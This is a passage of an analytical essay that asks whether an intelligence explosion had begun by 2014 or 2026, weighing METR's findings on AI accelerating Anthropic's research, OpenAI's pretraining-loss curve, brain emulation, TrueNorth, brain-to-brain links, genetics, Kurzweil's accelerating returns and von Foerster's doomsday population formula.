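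METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it had little confidence in the exact number. Taken literally, that means AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The models mostly worked as assistants, and human researchers remained in control. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

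This is much better evidence than anything from 2014, but METR listed reasons why it might mislead. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But further automation of research could make the estimate too low.

Employees reported a much larger gain in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. But the two figures could both be right. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Engineers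 call this Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at the company, where human code review had become the bottleneck.

Amdahl's law also implies that if 45% of the work stayed at human speed, infinitely fast AI could make the whole only 2.2 times as fast as before, and *p* would fall towards zero as the models improved. The loop can keep accelerating into a runaway only if AI takes over the remaining work as well. For an intelligence explosion, the rise in Claude's share of research therefore matters more than the number of lines of code it writes. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times during the assessment.

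Outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and might be "a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but the redactions also protect a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

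The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. The case for a steady speed-up depends on unreleased models. Anthropic's own view also changed quickly. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later said the company's public risk report from that month had understated the acceleration.

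The sceptical case rests on work outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared well-known forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. He found that the systems handled much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability also grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, so his finding doesn't contradict METR's, but it gives reason to doubt that a doubling on well-specified tasks means a doubling in AI research as a whole.

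### OpenAI's steep curve

OpenAI has published a different measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, a stage called pretraining. Log-perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

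*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Each further reduction in loss ordinarily takes more computing than the one before, so the acceleration is striking. It also looks like what one would expect if AI had begun to improve AI.

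OpenAI gives a more ordinary explanation. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in a smaller part to automation", though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar view from public information. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power to apply it to. In the growth equation, this is a temporary jump in *c*, which gives no information about *p*.

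The flat part of the curve is also misleading. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure although almost three years separate them. Reasoning advanced greatly in those years through later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Log-perplexity missed most of the progress made before 2026, so it exaggerates the contrast with what followed. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, Toby Ord's concern that the bend may be an artefact of the measurement.

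Pachocki's forecast is bolder than his account of the past. He had watched one model after another fail at open mathematical problems until a new one suddenly solved many. He thought the same could happen in pretraining research, with many advances in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He acknowledged that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take time and computers. But he pointed out that researchers have repeatedly missed simple insights for years, and a machine could find such insights quickly.

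### Is *p* above 1?

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI speeds up AI research when people direct it. In 2015, Yampolskiy called this indirect recursive improvement, meaning that a person and an AI program together produce the next program. He thought a limited version was already under way because programmers were using steadily better tools. He hesitated to call it self-improvement because the people involved were not becoming more capable. That is still true, but they now do a smaller share of the work.

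It does not establish that *p* is above 1. One would expect to see a single doubling of speed early in a runaway, but also if a useful tool spread through a company once. The compiler in Yampolskiy's example also gained 20% on its first pass. Another problem is that *p* depends on where the capability scale puts zero. If the pace of progress doubled while a capability score rose from 127 to 149, the formula would give *p* = 4.3, an extreme runaway. Subtracting 120 points from every score would change nothing about the models, but the formula would then give *p* = 0.5.

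The next few rounds will be more informative. If the pace settles at about twice its old rate, the speed-up was a one-time step. If the pace keeps doubling with each similar gain in ability, without faster growth in computing or staff, that would be strong evidence of a runaway. To tell the difference, an observer needs to know the pace of progress for several successive models, the resources behind each, and how much of each gain came from AI. METR has seen such data for one company, but most of it is still secret.

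## Did brain science, biology or networks show it by another route?

An intelligence explosion need not start with AI software. Vinge and Kurzweil also thought people might copy the brain, connect it to computers, improve it biologically, or find that their networks had become intelligent. Laboratories made real progress on most of these routes in 2013 and 2014, but none came near producing greater-than-human intelligence. Where the gap can be calculated, the best results often fell short by factors of thousands.

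### Simulated brains

In 2013, a Japanese and German team used Japan's K computer to run the largest nerve-cell network simulation up to then. A simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and, when the total crosses a threshold, sends a pulse called a spike to other neurons. Each connection, or synapse, has a strength that determines how much a spike counts. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) announced a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. The full paper, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014), reported a slightly larger network of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. The machine's 82,944 processors took about 41 minutes to compute one second of activity, so the network ran roughly 2,500 times slower than a brain.

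RIKEN called this 1% of the human brain's network, but the share depends on whether one counts neurons or synapses. It is about 2% of the brain's 86 billion neurons. For synapses, it is 1% if the brain has a quadrillion and 11% if it has 100 trillion, and researchers use both estimates.

Size was a problem, but a bigger one was that the network had nothing to learn. Some synapses did change strength according to the timing of spikes, which is one way brains learn, but the researchers had connected the neurons at random and fed them random background noise. Kunkel and colleagues wrote that their purpose was "not to gain neuroscientific insight" but to provide the technology for full-scale simulations. They succeeded at that, but their success is not evidence about intelligence.

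The run does cast doubt on a popular argument about hardware. In Zorpette and Horgan's 2008 report, Horgan multiplied a quadrillion synapses by ten signals a second to get ten quadrillion operations a second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to pass that figure within a decade, and the K computer did so in 2011. Yet it could simulate only about a hundredth of such a network, and did so 2,500 times slower than real time, a combined shortfall of more than 200,000 times. Most of the difficulty lies in storing the synapses and delivering the spikes, not in the arithmetic. The trend in processor speeds therefore could not show when copying a brain would become possible, though an AI program doesn't have to imitate neurons and may need much less computing power.

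The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a better test than a giant random network, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the whole animal, raised about $120,000 from the public in spring 2014. Its simulated body could already swim, but its muscles followed a rhythm supplied by the programmers rather than one produced by simulated neurons. Later that year Timothy Busbice, one of the project's founders, loaded a simple model of the worm's wiring into a Lego robot, which moved about and stopped near obstacles. Many other wiring patterns might make a two-wheeled robot do much the same, so the demonstration would have been stronger if it had included a second robot with scrambled connections. The map also leaves out the strength of each connection and the chemical signals that spread outside the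 synapses, and in 2014 nobody could yet turn it into a working simulation of the worm.

The Human Brain Project was far more ambitious. The European Union started it in October 2013, planning to spend more than €1 billion over ten years. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within a decade. In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, and several hundred more soon added their names. They thought the project's approach was too narrow, objected to a plan to drop cognitive neuroscience from its core, and threatened to boycott the project unless the Commission reviewed its science and management.

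The signatories had a stake in how Europe spent its research money, and the dispute was partly about who ran the project. But in 2015 a mediation committee agreed with much of their criticism, and the project changed its leadership and aims. It ended in 2023 with brain atlases, shared data and software, but no simulation of a working human brain.

Computers have since grown large enough to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer work, predicted in 2013 that the next generation of supercomputers would be able to simulate the whole brain at the level of neurons and synapses, and he hoped to have them within ten years. He was nearly right. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons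 in each small region and the likelihood of connections between regions, then drew the individual connections at random. To save computer memory, their program can discard a synapse and regenerate it from a random seed when a spike has to pass through it. This ingenious method works only because the synapses never change and hold no memories, whereas some synapses in the K computer's network could change.

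The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as something that reproduces a system's outputs, and an emulation as something that also reproduces their internal causes. By that definition, the giant runs aren't yet simulations of a person, since they produce no human behaviour.

Researchers lack data about real brains. By 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's nervous system, and they were usually too slow to catch individual spikes. Biologists had complete wiring maps of the worm and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to map its wiring was a cubic millimetre, around a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

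Brain emulation has progressed, mostly in small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm now reproduce some basic behaviours, and models of the fly's whole brain have predicted how its circuits for feeding and grooming respond. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, mapping the human brain's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that just having people check the map of a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Better AI is reducing that work, so brain emulation may speed up because of advances in AI rather than as an alternative to them.

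### IBM's TrueNorth chip

IBM designed hardware organized more like a brain, instead of simulating a brain on ordinary hardware. An ordinary processor keeps memory separate from its calculating circuits and spends much of its energy moving data between them. TrueNorth, which IBM presented in August 2014, has 4,096 small cores that each contain both and communicate by spikes. According to *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014), the chip has one million neurons, 256 million synapses and 5.4 billion transistors. It used 63 milliwatts, less than a small torch, while processing low-resolution video at 30 frames a second.

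In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, the project's leader, Dharmendra Modha (2014), explained why power mattered. A simulation with 100 trillion synapses had run 1,500 times slower than real time on 96 racks of one of the world's largest supercomputers. He estimated that running it in real time would take 12 gigawatts, the output of about a dozen large power stations, while a human brain needs 20 watts.

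Modha hoped to put 4,096 TrueNorth chips in one rack, which would have a trillion synapses and draw about 4 kilowatts. A hundred such racks would match the brain's 100 trillion synapses and draw 400 kilowatts. That is 30,000 times less than his 12 gigawatts but still 20,000 times more than the brain uses. The chip was therefore a large step in efficiency, and it is among the 2014 results that best support people who expected brain-like hardware.

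But a hundred racks of TrueNorth would not have been a mind, because nobody knew how to set the synapses. The chip could not change them as it ran, although the team planned to add learning. Modha said, "we have not built the brain, or any brain here." TrueNorth turned out to be an efficient way to run the kind of networks that AI laboratories were already building. IBM's researchers later used it to recognize images and speech with deep learning, at close to the best accuracy of the time and on at most 275 milliwatts.

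Intel's Hala Point, a brain-inspired system from 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Its synapse count is about a thousandth of the lower estimate for the human brain. Most of the field has chosen different hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain modellers have moved towards graphics processors, the kind of chip used to train most AI systems.

### Messages between brains

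Intelligence amplification needs a fast connection between a brain and a computer. Vinge (1993) thought that even 100 bits (yes-or-no answers) per second, sent directly from the brain, would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. He estimated a link into the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but only if surgeons could place a huge number of electrodes with great precision.

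In 2014 two teams published experiments in which they sent information directly from one human brain to another. Both teams read the sender's brain with electrodes on the scalp and stimulated the receiver's with a magnetic coil held against the head, so neither sender nor receiver needed surgery.

Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. A screen showed the sender one bit at a time. He imagined moving his hands to send a 1 and his feet to send a 0. A computer recognized the difference in his brain signals and emailed the bit to Strasbourg, where a robot turned a magnetic coil to one of two positions over the receiver's visual cortex. One position made the receiver see a flash of light and the other didn't, and the receiver said aloud which had happened.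 The team used an eye mask, earplugs and control tests to make sure the receiver wasn't responding to the sound or touch of the machine.

The link carried two bits per minute, or 0.033 per second, which is 3,000 times slower than Vinge's figure. The useful rate was even lower because the team sent seven copies of each 20-bit word to correct for errors, which affected 11% of the bits in one trial and 4% in the other. A four-letter greeting took 70 minutes.

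In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) had three pairs of people play a simple computer game from buildings about a mile apart. The sender could see a rocket flying towards a city but had no controls. When he imagined moving his right hand, a pulse from a magnetic coil made the receiver's hand jerk and hit a touchpad, firing a cannon. The pairs destroyed 83%, 25% and 37.5% of the rockets, and none when the team turned the coil so that it could not move the hand. The most successful pair also shot down 37.5% of the friendly supply planes.

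The team left at least 20 seconds between pulses to keep the magnetic stimulation well within safety limits, which capped the link at 0.05 bits per second, 1/2,000 of Vinge's figure. The signal itself took only about 0.65 seconds to get from brain to touchpad, so the link would have been faster without the pause, but each pulse would still have meant only "fire".

Both experiments were careful proofs of principle, and Grau and colleagues admitted that their speed was modest even by the standards of existing brain-computer links. But neither extended anyone's intelligence. Rao's receivers could not see the game and listened to music or an audiobook while someone else's intention moved their hand. Grau's receivers saw flashes that meant nothing to them until a computer decoded the sequence. All of them could have communicated far better by telephone, since Coupé and colleagues estimated in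 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits per second in a wide range of languages.

In later work, links between brains have remained slow. *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* (Hildt, 2019) describes one that joined three people for a game like Tetris, in which two senders told a third whether to rotate a block. Implants that read from a single brain have improved much more. In 2023 Willett and colleagues decoded attempted speech from a paralysed woman at 62 words per minute, though about a quarter of the words were wrong. If a word carries around ten bits, that is roughly ten bits per second.

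| Link | Bits per second | Compared with Vinge's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| India to France, whole word | 0.005 | 21,000 times slower |
| India to France, single signals | 0.033 | 3,000 times slower |
| Rocket game, upper limit | 0.05 | 2,000 times slower |
| Speech implant, 2023 | about 10 | 10 times slower |
| Ordinary speech | about 39 | 2.6 times slower |

In 2025, Wairagkar and colleagues turned a paralysed man's brain signals into a synthetic voice almost instantly, and listeners understood more than half of his words. Such implants already help patients greatly at a tenth of the speed Vinge mentioned, so helping patients takes less speed than he suggested. But they restore an ability that most people have. To amplify intelligence, an implant would have to do more for a healthy person than a screen and keyboard can.

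The main obstacle is how little we know about the brain, rather than bandwidth. In Zorpette and Horgan's report, the engineer Theodore Berger suggested that chips might one day let people upload expertise instantly. Andrew Schwartz, who had taught monkeys to control robot arms with implants, pointed out that nobody knew how the brain encodes memories. Rao and colleagues expected links between brains to carry only sights, sounds and movements in the near future, and abstract thoughts only after scientists understood how the brain represents them.

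### DNA letters, a yeast chromosome and the $1,000 genome

Some people expected biology to bring the singularity before machines did, and in early 2014 they had three impressive results to point to.

In January the sequencing company Illumina announced machines that could read a human genome for $1,000, a target geneticists had pursued for more than a decade. To reach that price, a buyer had to purchase at least ten machines, for about $10 million, and keep them busy. In March, Annaluru and colleagues reported in *Science* the first complete synthetic chromosome for yeast, whose cells have nuclei, as plant and animal cells do. They redesigned one of its 16 chromosomes on a computer, shortened it from about 317,000 DNA letters to 273,000, and built it from short pieces. Yeast with the new chromosome grew almost normally.

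In May, Malyshev and colleagues described in *Nature* a bacterium that carried two extra DNA letters. All known life uses four, which pair up as A with T and C with G. The team added a third pair at a single position in a small loop of DNA, and the bacterium copied it as it divided. The cells could not make the new letters, so the researchers supplied them in the surrounding liquid and gave the bacterium a gene from an alga that let it take them in. At that stage the extra pair did not code for anything.

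These teams had become better at reading, writing and extending DNA, but none of them worked on a brain. To raise human intelligence by changing genes, a biologist would have to know which changes help, and in 2014 biologists knew of almost none. That September, Rietveld and colleagues reported three common genetic variants associated with cognitive performance, after searching the DNA of more than 100,000 people for links to education. Each variant was associated with a difference of about 0.3 points on an IQ test. Intelligence depends on thousands of such small differences, so cheap sequencing mattered mainly because it would help researchers find more of them.

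The most relevant biological experiment got much less attention from singularity enthusiasts. In 2013 Han and colleagues transplanted human glial cells, which support neurons and influence their signals, into the brains of newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned several tasks faster than mice that had received mouse cells. But the transplants did not give them human intelligence, and the method offers no obvious way to improve a brain whose cells are already human.

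Parents can also choose among embryos. Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that picking the best of ten could add about 11 IQ points if geneticists could predict the inherited part of intelligence perfectly. Karavani and colleagues put the gain at around 2.5 points with the predictors that existed in 2019. Even the larger gain would leave the child well within the human range, and a child conceived in 2014 is still at school in 2026. Any biological loop of this kind takes about a generation per round, so it can't produce the sudden acceleration Vinge described.

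All three technologies have advanced since 2014. Since 2017, bacteria with extra DNA letters have used them to make new kinds of protein. In January 2025 researchers completed the last of yeast's 16 synthetic chromosomes, and a month later Ultima Genomics advertised genome sequencing for $80. Later that year the American company Nucleus Genomics was selling a service that let parents compare embryos on traits including predicted intelligence. None of these advances has produced a person with more than human intelligence.

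### The internet and its sensors

The network routes are the hardest to measure because few people have said what would count as success. In 2007, Brooks asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network. According to Zorpette and Horgan's report, Norvig said it had not. That is weak evidence, since neither man had described what such a property would look like.

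Vinge (2010) thought that people plus "the cloud" were already evidence of radical intellectual change in human culture. He was probably right about the change, but writing and printing also changed culture radically without creating a superhuman being. Nobody has shown that in 2014 the internet and its users surpassed people in every intellectual field, which was Vinge's own test for such a being.

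In 2010 Woolley and colleagues tested small teams on a range of puzzles and found that teams that did well on one kind tended to do well on others, as individuals do. Researchers could in principle give a similar test to a much larger online group, but nobody has tested the internet as a whole, and it is unclear who would submit its answers.

A mathematics project of 2013 and 2014 comes closer to a real trial. In spring 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 70 million apart. Terence Tao organized an open online collaboration, Polymath8, to reduce that number, and within about two months it was down to 4,680, far faster than one would expect from a single mathematician. But in November James Maynard, working alone, reached 600 with a new method (Tao found the same idea independently). The collaboration adopted it and reached 246 by the following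 spring. The network was excellent at improving and spreading ideas, but individuals came up with the ones that made the largest difference. It worked like a very good research team, which is less than the networked route requires.

Vinge thought that Digital Gaia, his route through embedded processors, would be harder to deny than an intelligent internet, because "reality itself would wake up". By that standard, it had clearly not arrived in 2014. The research company Gartner put the number of connected devices that year at somewhat under four billion. Most of them collected readings or followed simple commands. A thermostat that sends the temperature to a company's server does what its programmers specified, and so do a billion such thermostats. IoT Analytics, another research company, estimated the number of connected devices at about 21 billion for the end of 2025, but there is still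 no sign that together they form a mind.

The internet did contribute to machine intelligence in a different way. People had spent decades putting their writing and computer code online, and developers used that material to train the large language models that now lead AI. In his 2010 notes, Vinge described his routes as developing at the same time and affecting one another. He was right about that, although the internet's contribution was training material for models that AI laboratories built.

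## Were computing and invention speeding up towards a singular point?

In 2014 computers were still improving exponentially, but on most measures more slowly than ten years earlier. World population had once followed a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, more closely than any computing series did, but it stopped following it in the 1990s.

### Kurzweil's law and its 49 machines

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology evolves as life does, using the best results of each stage to make the next. Better tools speed up the work and success attracts more money, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which he called double exponential growth. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then hardly at all. But when one method nears its limit, engineers switch to another, and he thought the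 successive S-curves would add up to continued exponential growth.

His main evidence was a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers, from the machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of his day. He plotted how many calculations per second each offered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. By his account, the figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Machines that were poor value for their time were less likely to become famous, so the sample probably makes the trend look smoother than it was, but no plausible choice of machines would remove growth this large.

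To explain the curve, he supposed that computing power rises in proportion to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. This gives d*W*/d*t* = *cW*, which is only ordinary exponential growth. To get the second exponential, he added spending on computing, which also grows exponentially, so that d*W*/d*t* = *c*·e^(*gt*)·*W*. The growth rate is now *c*·e^(*gt*), which rises only because people spend more each year. Spending on computers can't outgrow the whole economy forever, so this acceleration has to end even if engineers keep having new ideas.

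Kurzweil derived the curve a second way, from the value of networks, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. If a network with *n* members is worth *n* log *n*, the result is again double exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. If it is worth *n*², as the engineer Bob Metcalfe proposed, the same reasoning gives d*W*/d*t* = *W*², and knowledge (*W*) would become infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil chose *n* log *n* because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data matched a double exponential. So Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, did not believe that his data pointed to a mathematical singularity.

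Kurzweil's three doubling times could support either a hyperbolic curve or the curve from his own formula. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero, and a line from three years in 1930 to one year in 2000 reaches zero in 2035. Kurzweil's formula gives no singular date for the same figures.

### The hardware of 2014

The formula Kurzweil fitted to his machines gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). For 2014 that is about 16 trillion, doubling every 12 months. In September 2014 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the GTX 980, that did about 5 trillion simple calculations per second and cost $549. At that price, $1,000 in year-2000 dollars bought about 12.5 trillion calculations per second. That figure leaves out the price of the rest of the computer, and ordinary processors did much worse, but the result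 is impressive for a formula fitted to twentieth-century machines.

However, the formula predicted growth that was too fast. For 2023 it gives about 11,000 trillion calculations per second per $1,000, close to Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's best gaming card at the start of that year offered about 90 trillion in the same dollars, roughly 120 times too few. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use reduces the shortfall to about 15 times. The research group Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021. Both the double exponential and the hyperbolic curve required the doubling time to shrink, but it had lengthened.

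Kurzweil's 2001 essay described Moore's law as a quadrupling every 24 months, because a chip held twice as many transistors and they ran twice as fast. The doubling in speed ended in the mid-2000s. Until then, smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so engineers could speed them up without making the chip hotter. Eventually transistors became so small that current leaked through them even when they were off. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, so faster chips would have overheated. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which speeds up only work that programmers can divide into parts.

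| Measure | Earlier pace | Pace by 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel's largest processors | Doubling about every two years from 1971 | About the same, with 5.6 billion on one chip |
| Clock speed of Intel's desktop processors | From 0.1 to 3.8 billion cycles per second, 1994–2004 | From 3.8 to 4.0 billion, 2004–2014 |
| Calculations per unit of energy | Doubling about every 1.6 years until 2000 | Doubling about every 2.6 years since 2000 |
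| Speed of the 500th fastest supercomputer | Up 90% a year, 1994–2008 | Up 55% a year since 2008 |

The energy figures come from the researcher Jonathan Koomey. They weaken what had seemed the strongest indicator on Davison's list, because the trend had already slowed by the time Koomey noted it in 2011.

Intel said transistors were still getting cheaper, while some analysts thought that for other manufacturers the cost had stopped falling a generation earlier. Intel's newest process was late, and in July 2015 its chief executive said the interval between generations was now closer to two and a half years than two. Earlier predictions of the death of Moore's law had been wrong, and Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quoted *The Economist*'s remark that such predictions are nearly as old as the law.

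None of this directly refutes the law of accelerating returns, because Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But his law requires a new method to take over without a loss of pace, and he expected that method to be three-dimensional circuits. By 2014 manufacturers were selling memory chips with stacked layers, but not processors built that way. Graphics processors kept improving fastest, and they were made by the old method and contained thousands of copies of a simple calculating unit.

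### Vinge's levelling sign

Vinge had expected hardware to level off in the early 2000s if there was to be no singularity, and clock speeds levelled off at almost exactly that time. But they did so because of heat, whereas Vinge had expected chips to become too complex for anyone to design. Designers were still doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, with software doing most of the layout. The levelling off of clock speeds therefore counts against Kurzweil's curve much more than against a singularity of Vinge's kind.

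Some evidence in 2014 supported his later version of the sign, in which customers stop wanting faster machines. Sales of personal computers had fallen by about 10% in 2013, the worst drop on record, and many owners saw no reason to replace a machine that was already fast enough. But people were buying more than a billion smartphones a year, so demand had shifted to phones.

In his USENIX talk, Vinge also expected simple, regular hardware, such as memory and signal-processing circuits, to keep improving after other hardware had levelled off. This describes the years after 2005 quite well, since graphics processors are regular in the same way. Vinge had listed this pattern as a symptom of a future without a singularity, in which nobody could write software good enough to use the hardware. But large neural networks consist mostly of multiplications that can run in parallel, so regular hardware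 turned out to be what AI needed.

### Computing for AI since 2014

The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown far faster than the chips have improved. In 2012 AlexNet's creators trained it on two gaming cards in under a week. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 40 million times as much computing to train GPT-4 ten years later, a doubling about every five months. At Epoch's rate for graphics processors, the computing power a dollar buys would have grown about 16-fold over the decade. The rest of the growth came mostly from buying far more chips, running them for longer, and using less precise arithmetic.

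The second exponential in Kurzweil's derivation comes from rising spending, which cannot continue indefinitely. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Epoch found that the cost of training the leading models had been rising about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, training a single model would cost more than $600 billion by 2032.

Chips have kept improving too. The largest graphics processors available in 2014 had about 7 billion transistors, and Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, a doubling about every two years. But a B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, and the doubling time for a single piece is about 2.6 years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* predicted in 2008 that computing per dollar would grow a billionfold within 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. At the pace Epoch measured, the gain over 25 years would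 be about a thousandfold.

Software gives Kurzweil's defenders a better argument. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. Combined with cheaper chips, this means that what a dollar buys doubles roughly every six months, which is faster than in Kurzweil's formula. But the estimate has a wide margin of error and covers only language models, and his forecasts were for calculations per second.

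Even here the doubling time has not kept shrinking, as it would in hyperbolic growth. The compute used in training runs grew exponentially at two successive rates, doubling about every 20 months until about 2010, in line with Moore's law, and then about every six months.

### A population formula with a date

The best-known hyperbolic fit is to world population, not computing. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. They supposed that because people can communicate and work together against nature, a larger human population grows at a higher percentage rate. Biologists usually assume that a crowded population grows more slowly because its members compete for food.

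With the constants they fitted, the population in year *t* is

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and the population becomes infinite. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the choice of Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. He and his colleagues argued that the date was surprisingly stable, since Charlemagne could have calculated it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30.

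| Year | Formula | People alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 million | about 300 million |
| 1804 | 0.85 billion | 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6 billion |
| 2014 | 14.3 billion | 7.3 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The values are for the start of each year. The formula tracks two centuries of growth well, but at the beginning it gives only about a third of the population that demographers now estimate. Extended backwards, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as the paper itself pointed out. Two of the paper's secondary constants are also wrong. It gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but the correct figure is about half. Its constant for the growth rate, 5.5 × 10⁻¹²,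 holds only if the exponent is exactly 1, and with 0.99 it is about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². Neither error affects the date.

Accounts differ on when world population left the curve. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts it at around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the formula in 1994. Both are nearly right, because the population fell below the formula's prediction at about that time. The slowdown was visible earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970, although the formula required it to keep rising. By 2014 the formula required 7.7% a year, and the real rate was about 1.2%.

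So in 2014 an observer could already see that the most successful hyperbolic curve on record had failed, twelve years before its date of November 2026. That date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level and doubted that this would be easy. According to IBTimes UK, the rate is now slightly below half that level. Most of the fall came from parents' own choices, without the central control mechanism that the paper proposed.

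### Later dates: 2052, 2078 and 2047

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) found that population, world output and share prices had all grown faster than exponentially, consistent with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They took this to mean a change of regime, like water reaching its boiling point, and did not expect anything to become infinite. They thought the fall in population growth since 1970 showed that the change had probably begun.

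The date 2052 depends on an extra assumption, that the curve oscillates faster as the singularity approaches. These oscillations help to determine the date. A plain curve without them gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones share index and 2067 for the Standard & Poor's index. The paper acknowledges that many different curves fitted almost equally well. Curves with the date fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all captured the acceleration, though the later dates fitted recent data better and early data worse.

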